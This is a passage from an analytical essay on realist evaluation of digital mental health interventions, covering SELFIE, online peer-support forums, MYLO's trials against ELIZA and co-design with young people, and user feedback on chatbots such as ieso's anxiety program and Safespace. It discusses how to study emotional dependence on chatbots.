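Pawson and Tilley set out the realist method in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. The method starts from the view that causes are underlying processes, which produce their effects only in the right conditions. Gunpowder can explode because of its chemistry, but a flame won't set it off if it is damp. Realists reject what they call the successionist view, that one thing causes another if the second regularly follows the first. Someone who only counted how often flames led to explosions would get an average that depended on how much of the powder was dry.

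In a social programme, these processes are people's responses to what it offers, which nobody can observe directly. According to Bonell and colleagues, realists distinguish three levels: data, events and mechanisms. In SELFIE, what a participant tells an interviewer is data, the frank entry the participant typed into the app is an event, and the sense of privacy that made the entry possible is a mechanism. Researchers have to infer the event from the data, and the mechanism from both.

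The method has five main steps:

1. Evaluators write down how the programme is supposed to work, using earlier research and interviews with the people who designed it.
2. They turn this into context-mechanism-outcome configurations.
3. They collect whatever data bear on each configuration, including numbers. In interviews they often describe the theory to participants and invite them to confirm, refute or refine it, as *A realist evaluation of a home-based end of life care service* explains.
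4. They compare people and places where the outcome differed, and work backwards to the mechanism that could have produced the difference.
5. They revise the theory and test it again elsewhere.

According to Van Belle and colleagues, such research starts with "a fragile theory and ends with a fallible model". They expect the theory to be useful in other places even if the programme itself is not, because the same programme can set off different responses there.

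### The realist evaluation of SELFIE

In *Working mechanisms of the use and acceptability of ecological momentary interventions*, Postma and colleagues (2024) applied this method to SELFIE's app. They formed three initial theories from the literature, interviews with two outside experts, and a focus group with four people who had helped develop or introduce the program.

To test the theories, they interviewed 15 people who had completed SELFIE, out of 23 invited. They also held a focus group with four SELFIE therapists and used feedback questionnaires from 61 of the 85 people in the SELFIE group. Two researchers built a set of codes from the first interviews, compared their coding of five interviews, and picked out passages where participants explained why something had changed. They then decided whether each passage was a reason to accept, refine or refute a theory.

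| Initial theory | What participants said | Revised theory |
|---|---|---|
| An app that feels personal, anonymous and easy to reach lets people take part without shame | They always had their phone with them, and wrote things they would not have said aloud | Constant access and a sense of privacy lead to more open and active participation |
| Repeatedly raising self-esteem in the moment, in different situations, raises it in general | One participant became less afraid of criticism at work and elsewhere | Practising a skill that applies in many situations spreads the benefit |
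| Technical faults and unwelcome reminders limit the effect and make people drop out | One put off the exercises after a login problem, and the reminder sound startled another | Faults and badly timed reminders irritate people, who then take part less or later |

Postma and colleagues made small but useful changes to the first theory. They replaced "anonymity" with "privacy" because participants knew that their therapist could read some of what they wrote. They also found in the interviews that participants who could get quick help through WhatsApp were less bothered by technical faults.

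The change to the second theory is harder to justify. After their interviews, Postma and colleagues dropped the idea that the app works by raising self-esteem in the moment, but people may not notice or remember such small shifts. The trial asked participants to rate their self-esteem during the day, and the SELFIE group scored higher by 0.24 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.48). This fits the dropped theory but doesn't confirm it, because the trial measured momentary and general self-esteem at the same stages. Researchers could choose between the theories by checking whether people whose momentary self-esteem rose early in the program later had larger gains in general self-esteem.

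In the other two theories, the outcome is how actively people took part. Postma and colleagues inferred that active participation raises self-esteem, but the Limbic Care trial gives some reason to doubt this. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the contribution of the therapist's sessions to their self-esteem at 5.3 and that of the app exercises at 4.7.

Postma had helped develop and deliver SELFIE, although the researchers did not interview anyone they had treated. People who liked the program may also have been more willing to talk about it, and some interviews took place months after it ended.

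### An average beside a configuration

The configuration about privacy is the clearest of those that Postma and colleagues reached.

| | Trial | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | SELFIE raised self-esteem by 2.3 points on average | When people get the program through an app (context), they can do the exercises alone (resource) and feel that nobody will react to what they write (response), so they answer more honestly (outcome) |
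| Compared with | Usual care | Nothing |
| What a service could decide | Whether to offer SELFIE alongside usual care | How to set up the app and explain it to users |
| What remains unknown | Which parts helped, and whom | Whether honest answers raise self-esteem, and by how much |

Boonstra, Daemen and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-utility and cost-effectiveness of SELFIE*, followed the trial's participants for about two years. Counting lost work as well as healthcare, they estimated that SELFIE cost €53,986 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (the equivalent of one year in full health). If the Dutch health system would pay €50,000 for such a year, SELFIE had a 49% chance of being good value. Among people recruited through specialist mental health services, the chance was 87%, and SELFIE seemed to save money. A specialist clinic therefore has a better financial case for offering SELFIE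 than a youth centre that recruits from the general public, although nobody knows why the results differed.

Based on the configuration, a service could decide to put the app on people's own phones and tell them exactly which entries a therapist can read. Both steps are cheap and unlikely to do harm, so fifteen interviews may be enough evidence for them. The interviews would not justify removing the therapist on the grounds that participants valued privacy, because that would change the program the trial tested. Reininghaus and colleagues recommend new trials that vary the number of sessions and the parts of the app.

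### Whether a trial can be realist

The SELFIE researchers kept the trial and the realist evaluation separate, while the team behind the anti-bullying trial in schools planned to combine the two. Bruno Marchal, Ray Pawson and their colleagues called realist trials "an oxymoron" in 2013, but *The three stages of building and testing mid-level theories* (Jamal, Fletcher and colleagues, 2015) still set out a plan for testing configurations in the anti-bullying trial.

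Van Belle, Marchal and their colleagues objected that all but one of the "mechanisms" in the plan were activities. The exception was increased commitment to school among disengaged students, a response that might be a mechanism. They also objected that the plan listed contexts and mechanisms as separate variables to be tested one by one. If a mechanism operates only in a certain context, separating the two loses the connection that realists want to explain. Van Belle and colleagues would still use numbers, but only as signs that a context or mechanism is present.

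In reply, Bonell and colleagues restated their theory in realist terms. The programme gives staff and students resources, which they may use to break down barriers between them, and students may then feel more committed to school. The team would treat its statistics as indirect evidence of this process. It considered random assignment "philosophically trivial", a practical way to make the groups alike. The realists Pawson and Tilley had used the example of an education programme for prisoners, whose evaluators compared reoffending with the rate they expected from past records. If realists can accept that comparison, it is hard to see why they should reject one between randomly assigned groups.

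Bonell and colleagues have the better of the philosophical argument. The practical objection, that a trial can test only a few simple configurations, is more serious, as SELFIE's own figures show. The confidence interval for its effect extends 0.28 on either side of 0.54. Suppose that half the participants had a phone that nobody else looked at, and the other half shared theirs with a parent or sibling. If *s* is the standard error of the overall effect, the standard error of the difference between the effects in the two halves is

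*√(2s² + 2s²) = 2s*

because each half has half as many people, which doubles the variance, and the two variances add up. The interval for the difference would therefore extend about 0.56 on either side. If SELFIE's effect were 0.72 for people with a private phone and 0.36 for the rest, the average would still be 0.54, but the trial would probably not detect the difference of 0.36. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many participants, or about 700, and adding another context would take more again.

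### Configurations that cannot fail

Bonell and colleagues wrote that if their analyses found nothing, they would not immediately conclude that the mechanism did not exist. Schools might not have used the programme properly, or something else might have counteracted it. Either could be true, but if evaluators can always give such a reason, no result will count against their theory.

Postma and colleagues report that SELFIE's reminders usually encouraged people to take part but annoyed some of them, who then took part less. An evaluator could explain either result after the event. To make a prediction, the theory has to specify in advance who will be annoyed and when. Postma and colleagues suggest that it depends on people's wellbeing, energy and focus. Researchers could test this by asking participants each morning how much energy they have, then randomly sending or withholding a reminder.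 The theory would pass if reminders increased practice on high-energy days and reduced it on low-energy days, and fail if they worked equally well on both. Each participant would provide dozens of comparisons, so the study would need far fewer people than a trial that compares different kinds of people.

Evaluators can revise a theory that fails, but they need new data to test the revised version. Warren and colleagues explain that in the school trial, the finding about pupils' sense of belonging came from a hypothesis the team formed after its first predictions failed. The finding was based on data from the same trial, so evaluators would need data from other schools to confirm it.

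### Benefit and harm in online forums

A realist synthesis applies the same method to existing research. *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer SupportForums* (Marshall, Booth and colleagues, 2024) is one example, based on 102 sources and interviews with 18 people who ran or moderated forums. Many of its 22 configurations come in pairs, in which the same feature helps in one case and harms in another.

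| Feature of the forum | How it can help | How it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | People who are ashamed of their problems reveal more | Some users bully others because nobody can identify them |
| Replies from other users | Prompt, kind replies make people feel understood | Silence or irrelevant replies make people feel ignored |
| Accounts of mental health services | Good experiences encourage readers to seek help | Bad experiences put readers off |
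| Advice on coping | Readers learn to manage their own problems | Posts that present self-injury as helpful make it seem normal |
| Removal of distressing posts | Other users feel safer | The people who wrote the posts lose a place to ask for help |

This is an advantage over a trial that reports one average. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey of a Dutch suicide prevention forum in which 35% of participants felt better after using it and 12% felt worse. An average change in mood would combine these groups, while the configurations suggest what might have gone wrong for the people who felt worse. But the configurations do not show how common each harm is, so a forum's owners could not use them to judge whether the forum does more good than harm.

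The two configurations about anonymity, which Marshall and colleagues present as rivals, are also too flexible. The context given for bullying is that users' identities are hidden, but this is true of everyone on an anonymous forum, so it cannot predict who will bully. Another configuration links poor moderation to hostile discussions. Combining it with the bullying configuration gives a testable theory that anonymity leads to bullying mainly where moderators are slow to act. Researchers could check whether bullying falls when an anonymous forum hires more moderators.

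Lobban, Caton and colleagues tested five of the configurations on seven British forums in a follow-up study, *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* (2025). They surveyed 791 users, interviewed 52 and analysed 240 posts. In the survey, 47% said the forum had made them feel less isolated, while 21% said it had not. Users who had posted were more confident about managing their mental health than those who only read. This fits the theory, but confident people may simply be more likely to post.

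Lobban and colleagues kept all five configurations in some form, but this is weak support because their study was unlikely to refute them. All five described benefits, and the survey covered current users, so people who had got little from a forum had probably already left. They also chose only posts that contained the words "thank you for", which were likely to be positive.

In interviews, some users said they felt responsible for strangers in distress, and one had dropped other things to reply to them. Users were more likely to feel responsible when they doubted that moderators would step in. Others said that writing a post helped even if nobody answered, which led Lobban and colleagues to add a theory that might also apply to chatbots.

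### An invented configuration for dependence

A PubMed search found no realist evaluation of a conversational agent. The configuration below is an invented example of what a realist theory of emotional dependence on a companion chatbot might look like.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Context | Someone has lost touch with the friend they used to confide in and has nobody else to confide in |
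| Resource | A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour and asks for nothing in return |
| Response | The person gets used to immediate comfort and begins to find other people slow and demanding |
| Outcome | Three months later, the person contacts friends less and is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable |

To test this theory, researchers could recruit people who already use such a chatbot and record whether each has someone to confide in. For three months, they would give a random half immediate replies and the other half replies delayed by 30 minutes, except in a crisis. Every month they would ask participants how demanding they found their friends, whom they had contacted, and how they felt without the chatbot. The theory predicts that immediate replies will increase dependence much more among people with no confidant than among the others.

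| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| Among people with no confidant, dependence is the same with immediate and delayed replies | That immediate replies cause dependence in this group |
| Immediate replies increase dependence equally in people with and without a confidant | That having nobody to confide in makes the difference |
| Dependence increases, but people do not first come to find their friends more demanding | That impatience with other people is the mechanism |
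| Dependence increases, but contact with friends does not fall | That this kind of dependence reduces contact with friends |

The researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference they would treat as no difference. If they chose 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 3,200 people to compare the effect of immediate replies on people with and without a confidant. With a much smaller sample, a defender of the theory could blame any null result on chance. The researchers would also have to follow up people who deleted the app, because some may have quit after noticing they were becoming dependent on it.

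## MYLO: interviews and co-design with users

The developers of Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), a chatbot from the University of Manchester, have consulted users several times and changed it in response, whereas the SELFIE researchers interviewed people about a finished program. MYLO has also been tested in three randomized trials, so users' opinions of it can be compared with its measured effects.

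### How a question is supposed to help

MYLO imitates the method of levels, a talking therapy based on perceptual control theory. According to this theory, people act to keep their experience in line with their goals. They become distressed when two important goals conflict for a long time, because pursuing one interferes with the other. For example, a man may want to be honest with his father but also to keep the peace. In this theory, goals form a hierarchy, and people resolve a conflict by keeping their attention on the higher goal behind it (in his case, perhaps, being a good son) until they see the problem differently. On this account, people make this change, called reorganization, for themselves, so the therapist asks questions and gives no advice.

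*Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) describes two jobs for the therapist. One is to keep the client talking about the problem in detail and in the present. The other is to notice disruptions in the client's speech or behaviour, such as a pause or a sudden laugh, which may mean another thought has intruded. MYLO receives only the text people send, so it has to ask about such thoughts. One of its stock questions is "What's running through the back of your mind while you're typing?"

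To keep people talking, MYLO searches each message for key terms and picks a question that a person wrote for one of them. *Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a conversation with someone whose mother is ill. MYLO picks up the word "sad", then "helpless", and asks why this is important. The user replies that they feel they should always try to help their family, but know they can't help with this illness. In two questions, the user has moved from a feeling to a rule they cannot keep, which is the kind of discovery the therapy aims for. MYLO's next question, "What would benefit you from being able to do this?", is clumsy and could follow almost any answer.

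### Three trials against ELIZA

All three trials compared MYLO with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a person-centred counsellor. ELIZA uses simple rules to turn what people type into questions. When a user in Weizenbaum's sample conversation says that her mother takes care of her, ELIZA asks who else in the family does. ELIZA is a good comparison for testing MYLO's theory because both programs mainly ask questions but differ in which ones they ask.

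*Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues, 2013) reports a pilot with 48 students. Distress fell with both programs, but students rated MYLO as more helpful and felt it did more to resolve their problem. Bird and colleagues then ran a larger trial with students and staff at two universities. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 112 people aged 51 to 90, recruited through the University of the Third Age, an educational movement for retired people. In the two later trials, participants had one conversation and rated their distress about a problem they chose from 0 to 10.

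| | Students and staff: MYLO | Students and staff: ELIZA | Older adults: MYLO | Older adults: ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes of use | 13 | 5 | 24 | 15 |
| Distress before | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Distress straight after | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Distress two weeks later | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

MYLO users ended up slightly less distressed in both trials, but the evidence that MYLO was responsible is weak. The university trial found no significant difference in distress. Only 67 of its 171 participants answered after two weeks, and the team assumed that the others had not changed since the conversation. Another 42 people had dropped out so early that the team could not tell which program, if any, they had received. Among the older adults, the difference was not significant right after the conversation and borderline at two weeks (p = .05). Neither trial found a difference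 in depression, anxiety and stress.

Users in both trials nevertheless rated MYLO as significantly more helpful than ELIZA. The older adults' ratings straight after the conversation were low for both programs, averaging 2.9 out of 10 for MYLO and 1.4 for ELIZA. The longer conversations with MYLO could explain some of the preference, though people may have kept talking because its questions were better.

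MYLO could still have a modest advantage that the trials missed. Both teams expected a difference of 0.31 standard deviations and calculated that 104 people would be enough to detect it. By the formula used for the Therabot trial, detecting it would take about 166 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.31²), or somewhat fewer after adjusting for starting scores. The trials also had no group without a chatbot, so distress might have fallen without either program.

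The pilot also measured signs of the mechanism, the change process that the theory predicts. These signs were associated with higher helpfulness ratings and larger falls in distress. But students who expected more from a computer program also found MYLO more helpful, and the pilot did not randomize the process or the expectations.

### What users found helpful and unhelpful

In *Agents of change*, Gaffney, Mansell and Tai (2020) asked users about individual questions from MYLO. They gave MYLO to 17 adults with problems ranging from bereavement to money worries, and 15 came back after two weeks. Each reread their longest conversation, picked two questions that had helped and two that had not, and explained why. Rereading ties people's answers to particular moments, which is probably more reliable than asking for a general impression. But because everyone had to pick two of each kind, their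 choices can't show how often MYLO was unhelpful.

Thirteen people said that a helpful question had let them see their problem in a new way. Twelve said a helpful question had made them more aware of the problem's details or the feelings attached to it, and eight said a helpful question had let them talk freely. These answers fit the theory. Ten people also mentioned questions that seemed understanding or compassionate, a quality that matters less in the theory but also comes up in research on companion chatbots.

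The most common complaint, from ten people, was repetition. Seven found a question confusing, and seven had lost faith in MYLO after a bad question. Trials rarely reveal this much about why people give up, and developers can act on these complaints without waiting for a larger study.

Five people disliked a question because it was too emotionally intense, and the researchers linked this to disengagement. This complaint is harder to act on because the therapy requires people to stay with what troubles them. An unpleasant question might help them, or it might drive them away before it can. Gaffney and colleagues cite research linking a moderate level of emotion in therapy to better results, but their own interviews could show only that a question had felt unpleasant.

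People also disagreed about the question asking what was running through the back of their mind. Four picked it as helpful and four as unhelpful, so deleting it to please some would have removed something others found useful. A realist evaluator would try to find out how the two groups differed, but eight people are too few for that.

The later phone version of MYLO learns from such reactions automatically. Users can rate each question as helpful, unhelpful or neither, and once MYLO has used a question with a particular term more than five times, it starts to favour better-rated questions. This should weed out confusing questions, but it could also weed out uncomfortable ones that would have helped later.

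### Redesigning MYLO with young people

Researchers at Curtin University in Perth, Australia, later redesigned MYLO with young people. Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe the work in *An Artificial Therapist (Manage Your Life Online) to Support the Mental Health*. Seven people aged 16 to 24 who had experienced anxiety or depression tried successive versions over about four months in 2022, and software developers used their comments to produce a version for phones. At the young people's suggestion, it let users change their profile name and colours, listed mental health services and had a button for calling a crisis line.

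The young people co-designed the interface but had little say in the therapy itself, because MYLO's theory and its rule against giving advice stayed the same.

Thirteen others then tested the new version for two weeks. Before a second test in 2023, the team added questions and key terms based on users' feedback and advice from a new youth panel. It also programmed MYLO to recognise signs of suicide risk or self-harm and point users to the crisis line. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* (Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second test.

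| | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| People who started and finished | 13 and 10 | 24 and 13 |
| Distress about their own problem (0 to 20) | Fell by 3.7 points | Fell by 3.8 points |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | Fell by 0.1 points | Fell by 1.9 points |
| Tendency to resolve goal conflicts (0 to 100) | Rose by 8.9 (2.1 to 15.7) | Fell by 1.0 (−9.0 to 11.0) |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 73.6 | 70.7 |
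| How far sessions hindered them (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Without a comparison group, these changes don't show that MYLO helped or that the new questions were better. The 2023 test lasted longer, involved different people and required them to log in.

ChatGPT had also appeared between the two tests. Six of the 13 people interviewed in 2023 compared MYLO with ChatGPT or similar chatbots, and several were disappointed. One had wanted to ask MYLO for time management strategies. Users rated 14 of their 90 conversations as helpful and 37 as unhelpful. MYLO may have improved, but less than people's expectations rose. The team could have tested this by randomly giving half the users the old questions and half the new ones.

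The results don't fit well with the theory behind MYLO, which is supposed to work by strengthening people's tendency to resolve goal conflicts. That tendency rose in the 2022 test but not in the 2023 test, yet distress fell by almost the same amount in both. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues suggest that people who were used to ChatGPT may have explored their conflicts less deeply with MYLO. That could explain why the tendency did not change in 2023, but not why distress still fell. Distress might have eased anyway, or the questionnaire may measure the tendency badly. The samples are also small enough that the difference between the two tests could be chance.

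Users' wishes sometimes conflicted. In 2022, seven of ten people wanted to return to old conversations, which requires an account, but many of them also worried about having to remember a password when upset. The 2023 version had accounts, and seven of the 24 participants had dropped out by the first weekly survey. The researchers suspect that downloading MYLO and logging in put some of them off.

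A deeper conflict is over advice. One participant in 2023 had turned to MYLO during a bad spell instead of to the usual people, and wrote that it made the problems worse because it offered no advice or practical help. This was a real harm, since someone in distress had gone to MYLO for something it could not provide. The complaint is weaker evidence that advice would have helped, because people in the British trial of personal advice gained no more from it than from small talk. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues plan to explain MYLO's purpose more clearly at the start, which would address the misunderstanding without changing the therapy.

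The team also plans to add a language model to recognise what users mean and check that the chosen question makes sense, while keeping the prewritten questions. It then wants to run a randomized trial that would, for the first time, compare MYLO's users with a waitlist group that doesn't use it.

### Who gets interviewed

Even a good interview study includes only the people who turn up. After the 2023 test, the team sent a survey about unwanted effects to everyone, including those who had dropped out. Eight people completed it, only one of whom had dropped out. The researchers report that the only person who attributed an adverse event to MYLO was the one who felt worse because it gave no advice. This is little reassurance about the 11 people who dropped out. Reading their conversations might have helped, as it did with Tessa, but only four of the 24 participants let the researchers read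 theirs.

A larger study had the same problem. Ieso, a British company that provides therapy for the NHS, developed a six-module anxiety program in which a chatbot with prewritten replies leads people through exercises, with some human support. *Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety* (Papiernik, Dzula and colleagues, 2025) reported on 299 people who had access to the program for up to nine weeks. The 203 who completed a usability questionnaire afterwards gave it an average of 78.6 out of 100, well above the scores for MYLO. The other 96 might have scored it lower, since people who find a program tiresome are less likely to finish it or answer questions about it.

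The researchers interviewed 21 people before they started the program and 16 of them afterwards. Interviewing people beforehand is a strength because people who have finished a program may misremember what they had hoped for. The interviews suggested five needs: easy access, practical solutions, a personal experience, guidance that leaves the user in control, and a sense of support. The program mostly met expectations, but people wanted it to be more personal and were frustrated when the chatbot misunderstood them.

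These themes are useful for design but may not represent all 299 participants. Interviewees volunteered and then booked one of a limited number of places within two days, which would tend to favour organised and interested people. The whole research team worked for ieso. The program included human support, which contributed to people's sense of being supported, so their satisfaction does not reflect the chatbot alone.

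User feedback can depend as much on who asks for it as on who gives it. In 2024, university counsellors in Switzerland offered 100 students Safespace, a chatbot built on GPT-4. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 accepted and 20 used it enough to be included in the analysis. Of the 22 students who gave feedback, 19 gave it in follow-up sessions with counsellors.

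Students described Safespace as a useful addition to counselling, and one stressed that it was not a replacement. They may well have meant this, but it is also the polite thing to tell a counsellor. Their reasons for not using the chatbot are more believable because they are mundane. Five mentioned technical problems, two forgot about it, and two preferred talking to people.

Six counsellors had tested Safespace before the students got it, and they had the developers rewrite its response to suicide risk. The researchers also gave it 100 posts from online mental health forums. Some replies were gibberish and others hinted at a diagnosis, so the developers added safeguards against both. Tests with professionals and simulated users can find faults like these before anyone is hurt, but they would not have shown that students forgot about the app.

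### What users can say about dependence

Pinna and colleagues write that use of Safespace was too low to reflect problematic dependence. That is reasonable, since students averaged about three sessions each, but they inferred it from the amount of use, and the counsellors had not offered the app to students they considered at high risk. Students used it most late at night and early in the morning, and the researchers think it filled a gap when other help was unavailable. An interviewer could check this by asking students whom they would otherwise have contacted and whether they still did.

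MYLO's users gave two reasons for using it that would look the same in logs. Some turned to it at night, when the people they normally talked to were unavailable. Others, including a 17-year-old who said, "I'm more private about it," were reluctant to talk to anyone. For the second group, MYLO might be practice for confiding in a friend or a substitute for it. One interview at the end of a month cannot show which, but another six months later might, if the interviewer asked whom the person had confided in since.

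Two of the eight people interviewed in 2022 said they had started asking themselves the kind of question MYLO uses when they were not using it. This is close to the opposite of dependence, since they would need the chatbot less if the habit lasted. The theory also predicts this habit, and a later study could check for it by asking former users how they had handled their latest problem.

People discuss dependence more openly online. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions about getting emotional support from AI. They found that people value chatbots for being always available, anonymous and uncritical, and for asking nothing in return. They also identified a tension between support and dependency. The same features could plausibly produce both, since it is harder to rely as heavily on a friend who is sometimes busy and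 needs help too.

In these discussions, people also work out together what their use of AI means. Some users treat support from AI as legitimate in their replies, and others challenge it. These replies may lead a person to see a habit as dependence, or to stop seeing it that way. A dependence questionnaire would record the person's answer but not how they arrived at it.

Forum posts cannot show how common dependence is. People with a dramatic story have more reason to post than people who got bored with a chatbot after a week, and Huang and colleagues warn that Reddit users may not represent other users of AI. People also write for an audience, so someone posting among enthusiasts may play down a problem that they would emphasise among critics. The people most affected may not post at all, because they don't see their use as a problem or would rather talk to the chatbot than to a forum.

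Users are also poorly placed to judge what caused a change in their lives. One participant in the 2022 test wrote that their health had got worse and that "MYLO did not make it worse." They were probably right, since they knew what else had happened that fortnight, but they could not be sure. Someone who blames a chatbot for a lost friendship can't be sure either. A researcher should take such a claim seriously as a hypothesis, record whether the chatbot use or the loss came first, and look for people who used the chatbot just as much and kept their friends.

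### Who decides what counts as better

One objection to relying on user accounts is that people may be satisfied with a program that does nothing for them. The trials comparing MYLO with ELIZA partly support this objection, since users clearly preferred MYLO although its effect on their distress was uncertain. But the outcome scale may be measuring the wrong thing.

In the 2022 test, participants' scores on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, hardly changed, but they improved by 3.7 points out of 20 on PSYCHLOPS, a questionnaire about the problems that trouble them most. MYLO may greatly help someone with a career decision or a bereavement without changing how they sleep or eat, and the PHQ-9 would not detect that help.

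The reply has merit, but letting users define the problem does not show what solved it. In the university trial, distress about the problems people chose fell almost as much with ELIZA as with MYLO.

The trials comparing MYLO with ELIZA combined the two approaches by letting participants choose the problem and randomly assigning the program. Researchers could study dependence the same way, by asking people at the start of a trial which parts of their lives they would not want a chatbot to replace. One person might name a weekly call to a sister, while another might be relieved to make fewer calls. The researchers could then compare how many people in each group had lost something they had wanted to keep.
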